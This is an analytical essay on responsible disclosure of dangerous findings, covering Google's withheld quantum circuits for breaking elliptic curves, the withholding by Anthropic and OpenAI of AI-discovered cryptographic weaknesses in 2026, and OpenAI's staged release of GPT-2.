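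Readers also had to trust the testing program. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* warned that nobody had independently audited it. In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found errors that made the program accept false claims. Ryan produced a proof of a circuit that supposedly needed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking software accepted it as valid. Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version of the program on 15 April. The errors did not affect their scientific claims. Ryan could find the errors only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it.

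### Why Google held the circuits back

*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how the team reached its decision. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the circuits, found the improvement around mid-2025. He had published similar work before and wanted to publish this too, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would require.

This time colleagues objected to publishing the circuits. Gidney thinks a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years is unlikely, but he puts the chance above 10%, which is too high for a security planner to ignore. If one arrived that soon, some companies would not have replaced their encryption in time, and the published circuits might help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the circuits' resource requirements with a zero-knowledge proof. Gidney admits he was easy to persuade, partly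 because he had always wanted to publish such a proof.

This was a form of peer polling, and it changed the team's decision. The poll's quality is harder to judge because Gidney does not say how many colleagues objected or whether others disagreed with them. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google also "engaged with the U.S. government", but not what officials advised. According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote the paper, later called the result "academic censorship with ZK" (zero knowledge).

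A different group of peers would have given different advice. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls hearing about the plan before the announcement. It reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favoured publishing. Their field's long tradition of openness may have biased them towards that answer, just as a company and a government may be biased towards caution. Polling both groups would have been more informative than polling either one alone.

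Google argued publicly that people needed its new figures, because those who overestimate the resources an attack requires may wait too long to replace their encryption. It said it also had to give evidence, because unsupported figures could cause a panic among cryptocurrency owners. But Babbush and colleagues argued that the circuits themselves might give attackers a blueprint, so the team withheld them. The researchers compared their approach to coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw often delay publication for longer when it is hard to fix.

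Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same. They needed others to agree because, as in the simple model, a poll does little to prevent a false release if only one potential releaser takes it. On the day Google announced its result, physicists from Caltech and their new company, Oratomic, openly published a design for a machine that could break elliptic-curve keys. The machine would take about three years with 10,000 atoms as qubits, or a few days with 26,000.

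### How the secret came out

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, matched Google's circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) describes designs that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but up to about 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also published the code.

No leak was needed, because Schrottenloher adapted a technique to elliptic curves that Google's researchers had already published. The most resource-intensive part of point addition is a multiplication, and their October 2025 paper on a different quantum algorithm showed how to do such multiplications with fewer qubits. The technique splits a long calculation into two passes. The first records which steps the calculation takes and the second replays them, so the computer has to hold less in memory at once.

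Gidney says the team knew its earlier papers contained the clue and did not expect the secret to last the year. Quantum circuits for different purposes share many components, so hiding one advance may require hiding several others. Once the earlier work was published, any specialist who had read it could potentially have released the secret.

Schrottenloher did not try to rebut Google's argument for secrecy, writing that a full discussion was beyond the scope of his paper. He said he was following the earlier practice of making results reproducible. Google's internal poll determined only what Google would do and gave him no reason to change his own practice.

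Others soon improved on Google's circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the computing resources needed for point addition. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July, the best entry's score was less than half that of Google's better circuit. The contest task was slightly easier than what a real attack would require, but a version adapted for a real attack still scored lower than Google's.

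| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.2 billion |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 3.0 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 2.9 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |
| Contest entry adapted for a real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | 2.0 billion |

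The teams count qubits and gates slightly differently, so small differences in the table mean little. Other openly published work reduced one count but raised the other. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) cut the number of qubits to 835, but its full attack needs about two billion gates. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs that break a key with 25 to 28 million gates, less than half Google's lower figure.

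Drake helped to organise the contest, and Gidney and a Google colleague, Tanuj Khattar, commented on drafts of the paper about it. All three had co-written the Google paper, and within months of Google asking other teams to withhold their circuits, they were helping a project that published everything.

### Does announcing a secret speed its rediscovery?

Gidney now thinks that researchers should "just publish openly". He gives three reasons why zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to disclose such results.

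Announcing a hidden solution can draw attention to the problem. Few people work on quantum computing, and Gidney thinks an announcement could easily multiply the number working on the problem by a hundred. If a field would normally take ten years on average to find a method, a hundred times as many equally able researchers would take about five weeks. Newcomers are usually less able than specialists, so the effect would be smaller, but Gidney says Google's paper directly prompted a public contest on point addition.

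Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Gidney mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. The day after Google's announcement, Aaronson predicted the same effect for its circuits, and a reader of his blog pointed out that outsiders had rebuilt the ROCA attack within a week.

The proof also reveals who holds the secret, so an attacker knows whom to threaten. This danger was small in 2026, when nobody could have used the circuits, but it would become serious once someone built a quantum computer that could break codes.

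The timing somewhat supports the idea that the announcement sped up rediscovery. Nobody published comparable circuits in the five months after the October paper came out, but Schrottenloher did within two months of the announcement. He was already an expert on this problem and had recently co-written a paper on it, though, so he might have found the method soon anyway.

Announcing a result while withholding the method draws attention and hints that a solution exists. These drawbacks are as much a reason to say nothing as to publish openly. A partly disclosed secret may not last, but open publication would have revealed the method on the first day. Publishing openly was the better choice only if the two-month delay did more harm than good.

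### What the delay was worth

The delay gave the public almost no protection. No existing quantum computer could have run the circuits in April or May 2026, and two months made little difference when changing encryption will take years. Aaronson (2026), in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, reports that hardware experts he trusts think a code-breaking machine could exist by around 2029. To protect the public, the circuits would have had to stay secret for about three years. Even if the chance of rediscovery in any two months had been only 10%, the chance of their staying secret that long would have been about 15%.

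The published figures may also have been more useful to a hostile government than the circuits would have been. A government deciding whether to build a code-breaking machine needs to know how large the machine must be, and can find the best circuit later. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a mailing-list discussion begun by Simon (2026), Jeffrey Burdges argued that well-funded attackers could hire people to reproduce the result eventually. He suspected that the proof was a way to attract interest and gain time for further papers.

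Defenders benefited from the estimates. Symbolic Software began advising all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant encryption, though it called the evidence strong but not conclusive. It did not need the hidden circuits to give this advice. It reasoned that switching too early would waste some of a client's money, while switching too late could permanently expose the client's secrets.

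Secrecy made the figures harder to trust. Simon was usually doubtful about attacks whose details were withheld, and Symbolic Software called for other teams to reproduce the estimates, which Schrottenloher's paper did. Marin Ivezic, who advises organisations on the quantum threat, wrote in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that security teams could now use the figures with confidence. If Google had published everything in March, defenders would have had that confidence two months earlier, and attackers would still have had no machine that could run the circuits.

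Gidney's conclusion is therefore persuasive for this case. The drawbacks of the delay were small but still outweighed its benefits. The delay might have been more useful if a code-breaking machine had been weeks from completion, since people could have used the time to move their money or disable vulnerable systems. But attackers would also have tried hardest to recover the method then, and the people who held it would have been in the most danger.

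### The case for saying nothing

In *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (a CRQC is a code-breaking quantum computer), Ivezic (2026) predicts that companies and governments will respond by announcing less. Google failed to keep its secret because outsiders had exact figures to aim for and earlier papers to work from. A laboratory that announces nothing gives outsiders no target. Drake similarly told people in April to assume that the best algorithms would be censored from then on.

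Keeping a discovery secret has worked for long periods before. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and the company kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not rediscover it until the late 1980s. Ivezic has heard rumours that companies are already holding back quantum results, but says nobody has offered proof.

If Google had disclosed nothing, defenders would not have had its estimates, the one part of the disclosure that clearly helped them. Complete secrecy would also make fraud easier, because a company could claim to have broken an encryption system and say that secrecy rules prevented it from explaining how. Ivezic proposes demanding a demonstration, such as solving a public code-breaking challenge, which need not reveal the method.

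Secrecy would also be harder to maintain now than it was for IBM. Teams in France, China and the United States published more efficient attacks on elliptic curves in the first half of 2026. If one team finds a method and thinks it should be public, the others can't keep it secret by staying silent.

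## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

Google published exact figures for its quantum attack and withheld only the circuits. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less about a more immediate problem. While testing its own unreleased AI models, each company found weaknesses in cryptography that people use today. Both reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to make public. As of 7 December, neither had published its methods or named the affected algorithms.

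### From private talks to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and another federal agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work.

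| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic paused its AI research on code-breaking |
| November | Google brought its cryptography research almost to a standstill |
| 28 November | *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were holding back important findings about encryption |
| 30 November | Anthropic published papers on a different weakness, in lattice cryptography |
| 2 December | The NSA urged a faster move to new encryption, and eight technology companies backed the call |
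| 3 December | A British official confirmed that there had been a new discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had found the weaknesses |
| 6 December | Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI research into code-breaking |

In its advisory, the NSA told the people who run and supply national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It also revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but did not name the companies or the cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

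Anthropic (2026) published the joint statement with OpenAI three days later. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not say whether they had both found the same weaknesses.

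The public also doesn't know how serious the weaknesses are. They might only make an algorithm somewhat weaker than experts had assumed, or they might break it completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

### The result that Anthropic did publish

The lattice papers concern mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which two of the main post-quantum standards rely on. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the papers describe a quantum algorithm that could in theory solve such problems faster than any known method. Against the versions of these problems used in practice, however, the algorithm would be far slower than existing attacks, which are already much too slow to be a threat.

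Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published the papers in full so that others could check them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break, calculated that the attack would need at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations to break the standards.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
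|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Two standards meant to replace current encryption | Some cryptography now in use |
| Could anyone exploit them? | No | Not public, but officials see no immediate threat |
| What was published | The full papers | A warning to change encryption |

Within a few weeks, one company had sorted two results by hazard. Nobody could use the lattice attack, and engineers adopting the new standards had reason to know about it. A method for attacking present-day encryption might help criminals or governments before users could replace that encryption. Both decisions fit Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

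Anthropic's distinction between the two kinds of result may not last. The review group expects others to improve the lattice attack, though it left open whether the attack will ever become practical. In an interview quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people who design new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks can probably be applied to older algorithms too. A paper about future standards could therefore contain a clue to attacking present ones. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, but outsiders cannot check this yet.

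### One adviser for two discoverers

Either company could have published its findings without the other's consent. In the simple model, a second potential releaser raises the chance of a false release from 16% to 29%. If both companies treated the government's advice as final, the government alone made the decision, rather than whichever company was more optimistic, and this removed the selection effect between them.

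The government could also compare the companies' findings, which the companies could not easily do themselves. A company that asks a rival whether it has found a particular flaw reveals the flaw, but each could report to the government in confidence. Once officials had heard from both, they knew that more than one team could make such discoveries, which was a reason to warn people quickly. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

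The government's effect on the outcome is less clear. If neither company wanted to publish its methods, there was no selection effect to remove. The companies have not described any disagreement about publishing them, although they say they emphasised to officials the need to move "responsibly and quickly".

The NSA also had a stake in the outcome, as it did when it reviewed academics' papers in the 1980s, because strong encryption makes its work harder. It told people to replace their encryption, which is good evidence that it did not put eavesdropping first. But outsiders can't tell whether any advice to keep the details secret was meant to protect the public or the agency's own operations.

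Consulting the government also increased the number of people who knew something. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying that he had been briefed and could not give all the details. By 3 December part of the secret may already have leaked. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the affected algorithm was P-256, a widely used elliptic curve (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier, 2026). He did not know the details, and warned that cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" when it is merely weaker than expected.

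### People the government cannot bind

An American agency can make requests of American companies, but it has little influence over a laboratory in China or a mathematician in France. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

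Estimates vary on how long the American lead will last. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind, while Mowshowitz expects it would take them about a year to make similar discoveries. Schneier thinks stopping the research at OpenAI will help for a few months, until open-source models catch up. Theft could shorten any of these periods, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work.

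Replacing the encryption will take longer than most of these estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order had already brought the US government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

If somebody else has a 10% chance of finding the weaknesses each month, the secret has a 48% chance of lasting seven months, long enough for the two companies to finish, but only a 2% chance of lasting three years. For an even chance of lasting three years, the monthly chance of rediscovery would have to be below 2%. A chance that low seems optimistic if two companies found the same weaknesses within a few months of each other.

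A shorter delay could still be valuable if the most important systems switch to better encryption first, but it does less to protect messages already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Once the method is available, anyone who has stored such messages can decrypt them, even if their owners have since changed their encryption.

### The pause on further research

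Withholding a discovery is different from pausing the search for more. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's research chief told staff a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

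This is a default-to-abstain norm, but no condition for ending it is public. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 at least promised a conference.

The NSA is considering stricter measures, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at significant findings for the agency, and limits on what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Some cryptographers from other countries fear that the U.S. government could classify their work and bar them from seeing it.

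Much of the outside criticism has concerned these restrictions on research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports responsible disclosure, especially when people need time to assess and fix a threat. But she distinguishes caution in publishing discoveries from slowing discovery itself, and doubts that a few laboratories can contain mathematical results (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Castro similarly argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*).

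Anthropic and OpenAI both say that testing models before release finds weaknesses early and gives defenders time to act. Even so, they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause leaves defenders knowing less about what will break and when. If the companies later resumed the work with better models, many weaknesses might also be discovered at once. He still supports letting the government decide, and thinks a pause is worthwhile if the consequences of a break would be bad enough. Altman also told an interviewer that the government was right to set the rules.

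A pause has one advantage over withholding, because nobody can steal or leak a method that does not exist. But it cannot protect the findings the companies already have, and it delays the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders need to fix. Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months. For weaknesses that foreign laboratories will soon be able to find, Goldwasser's position seems stronger: companies should keep looking, under tight security, and be careful about what they publish.

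### A warning without reasons

Rumours began before any official announcement. They included claims that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. After the NSA's advisory, some people feared that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. One US official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

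The timing of the lattice papers made matters worse. On Monday the public learned of a theoretical weakness in two post-quantum standards, and on Wednesday the NSA told people to move to those standards immediately. Otto's report linked the NSA advisory to the lattice papers. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, by the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), presented the advisory as a warning about quantum computers.

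British officials helped to distinguish the withheld discovery from the lattice papers. The NCSC had said that the lattice papers gave organisations no reason to change their timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the other discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark". He would not identify the algorithms, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so he neither defended nor criticised the decision to withhold the details. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to act faster, and most others to take a "measured approach".

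Experts tried to infer the weaknesses from the NSA's wording. The agency had told organisations to check for certain algorithms, including most elliptic curves but not RSA. Filippo Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might do as a temporary substitute. Ryan Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured RSA and the larger curves. Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

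Organisations that could not yet adopt the new standards therefore had conflicting advice about what to use in the meantime. If Valsorda is right, the vague wording hid little from skilled attackers while confusing everyone else, but if he is wrong, engineers who follow his advice may be replacing the wrong systems first. As with Google's circuits, rivals also learned from the announcement that there was something to find.

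Valsorda found the advisory frustrating but still considered its message urgent. The advisory initially surprised Schneier, because the new algorithms have had less study and might be more vulnerable to AI. He decided that the problem was real and important but the more panicked statements were unwarranted.

The case for withholding the methods is stronger than the case for withholding the names of the algorithms. A replacement exists, as it did for Estonia's identity cards, but installing it everywhere will take years, and a published method could help attackers throughout that time. If the names had been published, users would have known what to replace first. Attackers would also have known where to look, but Valsorda had published a detailed guess on the day of the advisory.

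### What would show whether it worked

Nobody yet knows whether withholding the weaknesses will prevent any harm. That depends largely on when somebody else finds them and how many important systems have changed by then. If a foreign laboratory publishes the same findings in spring 2027, the delay will have helped only those who acted on the warning at once, but it may protect a large part of the internet if the findings stay secret until 2030.

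Whether the secrecy was justified will also depend on the details of the attack. If it needs more computing power than any attacker has, secrecy protected little and the alarm was mostly unnecessary. If a criminal group could have run it cheaply, even a few months' delay may have been worth the confusion. The dates of the discoveries would show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public.

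A lack of known attacks will be weak evidence either way. Mowshowitz expects that if China broke the encryption first, it would quietly use the advantage to gather intelligence. The ROCA researchers set a date on which outsiders could examine their work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether or when they will publish theirs.

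## GPT-2 in 2019: staged release and the people who copied it

OpenAI's earlier decision to release GPT-2 in stages is easier to judge than its secrecy over its cryptographic findings, because the release was complete within nine months. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing passages of text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It published progressively larger versions until it released the full one in November. By then, several other teams had built similar models, and each had to decide separately whether to release its own.

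### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a few lines, it could continue them for a page or more, and on familiar topics such as Brexit the result was reasonable about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and fake or abusive social media posts. The company published a technical paper, code for generating text and a version with 8% of the full model's parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger versions.

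Staff had begun to worry in 2018, as they tried the model out. In Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a senior employee said that colleagues had urged the company not to release it before that year's US elections, and also called the decision "a symbolic thing". OpenAI expected much stronger models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to caution before then.

Competition affected the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers said that one exciting use for a similar model was writing long, realistic articles. OpenAI's staff assumed Google would release its work in the usual way, and they wanted to shape the discussion first.

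OpenAI thanked 11 people for comments on a draft of its announcement, including Allan Dafoe, who later helped write the framework for comparing attackers and defenders. These acknowledgments do not show that they advised OpenAI on whether to release the model. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

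### Four sizes in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Promised to discuss its strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | Announced a staged release and began sharing larger versions with partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported its partners' early results |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

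OpenAI decided only in May to release the model in stages. In April, a member of its policy team had alarmed a colleague by pointing out how little research they had to base a decision on.

Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell tested how believable the text was. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles to show. An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had been trained further.

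OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. Even so, if one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written articles, about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had seen no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), was in Shevlane's words cautiously optimistic, because the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared.

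The Cornell team's later results helped to justify releasing the full model. Readers gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to go ahead. That reasoning is sensible for a single release, but a company that compares each version only with the one before may never find a reason to stop, however much the last version differs from the first. In August, in the post that released the 774-million version, OpenAI had said it was more cautious because of research on how convincing such text could be.

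### The teams that waited

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The company found these conversations difficult because they concerned unpublished work and because it was often unclear whom to contact.

Most companies with a similar model followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which was otherwise committed to open-source AI, said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but waited out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and kept it private, but published the training code, so anyone with enough of its chips could train a similar model.

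Shevlane attributes this restraint partly to how companies work. They can stop their researchers from publishing, and they employ lawyers and public relations staff who worry about bad press. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish.

In May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. In tests, people found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought the greatest danger was keeping such models from researchers, who needed them to prepare defences. He still held back the largest version at first, partly because publishing it might "rub people the wrong way". He sent it to researchers who asked by email, after looking up their names on Google.

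### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish his copy on 1 July. The project took him about 200 hours. Google gave him free computing time through a programme for researchers, which he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need".

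Leahy distrusted authority and believed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. He also argued that the technology might push people to get better at handling misinformation online. But he asked readers to send him arguments against publication and promised to change his plans if they convinced him.

The next day, Leahy had a call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, mentioning Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy was more concerned but still inclined to publish.

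Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research on making very advanced AI safe he admired. Shlegeris did not think that releasing the copy would do much direct harm, but he argued that far more dangerous systems would come later, and that researchers should already be getting used to waiting when a fellow researcher had safety concerns. Leahy agreed at once. Six days after his announcement, he wrote that he would not publish, because "there need to be commonly accepted safety norms" before anyone built something truly dangerous.

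This was peer polling, but Leahy did not decide by counting opinions. Many of the people who replied to him, perhaps most, supported publication, so a majority vote among them might well have led to the model's release. A single argument changed his mind, and it concerned the example he would set more than the harm his copy would do. He withheld the model but still stood by most of what he had originally written, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues mean by "comply in action, defy in thought".

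The episode was a weaker test than it first appeared. According to *the hacker learns to trust*, an online discussion of the decision, Leahy's copy was worse than the smallest version OpenAI had already released. Withholding it therefore protected nobody, and Leahy gave up little by doing so. He acknowledged that the gesture was symbolic. One commenter suspected that attention from people Leahy looked up to had swayed him. Another replied that a friendly hour with OpenAI's staff had not changed Leahy's plans, so the argument itself must have mattered.

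### The Brown University copy

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a working copy of the full model. On standard tests it was generally slightly worse than the original but better than anything OpenAI had released.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, reasoned that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it, so a great many other people could too. The group considered publication a reasonable first step towards countering abuse, since large language models were also the best tools for recognising machine-written text. Cohen also argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than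 it slowed replication.

Gokaslan and Cohen were right that copying GPT-2 was feasible. They estimated the cost of training at about $50,000, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. But the fact that others could publish a copy did not mean they would. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 in some form, yet two days before Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy, OpenAI reported that nobody had released a full-size model. Their argument about detection also had limits, because OpenAI had already published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2. Researchers could train detectors on these samples without anyone gaining a new generator, though the samples were no substitute for a model that researchers could modify and test themselves.

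Gokaslan and Cohen did not discuss their plans with OpenAI's policy team. They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, but nobody replied. Leahy had got a call within a day because he said what he intended to do, gave a date and invited objections.

Leahy's publicity may also have made consultation less likely the next time. Google's computing programme supported the Brown project too, and according to Gokaslan, its staff asked the students to release their model quietly because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. But Shlegeris, who changed Leahy's mind, had contacted him only because the announcement was public. By trying to avoid embarrassment, the programme discouraged the kind of public announcement that had allowed Shlegeris to step in.

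Nobody can know whether a similar conversation would have stopped the Brown release. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month, and he criticised OpenAI for waiting much longer. Shlegeris's argument about good habits did not depend on the length of the delay, but someone who thought the habit was bad would have had no reason to accept it.

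As in the simple model, persuading one person does little when several others can act. If six groups each have a working copy and an independent 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 74%. That chance falls below 25% only if five of the six firmly decide not to publish.

In September the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users choose a style, such as that of an online conspiracy-theory forum. Its researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, but had not consulted OpenAI itself. They argued that openness helped others to reproduce and check their work and to prepare defences, and that scientists' voluntary restraint could not adequately control misuse. Leahy had also sought outside advice, but unlike him, they released their model.

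### The criticisms

Many academics thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage, a view Howard (2019) summarises in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before they had. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its own work dangerous without implying that it is impressive.

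The employees' accounts suggest the worry was sincere, even though OpenAI wanted people to notice. The attention made companies nervous about releasing similar models, but it made copying GPT-2 more appealing to Leahy, who told Shevlane it was "much cooler to do something scary".

The complaint about excluding researchers is stronger. OpenAI offered Zellers's colleagues only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version, which they could not modify, so they built Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access, so they adapted Grover's published code to make their copy. OpenAI's restrictions on access therefore contributed directly to the release it was trying to delay.

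The company had reasons to be selective. One employee told Shevlane that computer scientists could help with detection but knew little about how propagandists might use the model in a particular country. Each additional copy would also have created another party who could release the model, as Xerox found when it circulated Merkle's paper. But hundreds of researchers wanted to study the subject, and the company had only four partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. This would reassure researchers that they would not lose access for reporting something unflattering.

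Critics who thought the danger was overstated were probably right about GPT-2 itself. By 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a comparable model for around $20, and much larger ones were freely available. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) observed that even in 2019 people could generate fake news on any topic through Grover's website. Withholding the largest models made them harder to run privately or train for a new purpose, but did not prevent people from producing convincing text.

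### Why the lack of misuse proves little

OpenAI's staged release could prevent misuse of a GPT-2-sized model only until 22 August, when the Brown copy became public. Anyone could download that copy for the next 11 weeks, yet in November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. Something other than withholding GPT-2 must explain the lack of such evidence from those weeks, and it may also explain the lack of it from the previous six months.

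Perhaps the model was not very useful to propagandists, who could already hire people to write. In that case, delaying it was a false withholding, though it was brief and did fairly little harm. Propagandists may also have needed more time to learn how to use the model, or they may have used it without anyone noticing. Good forgeries are hard to spot, the detectors were unreliable, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

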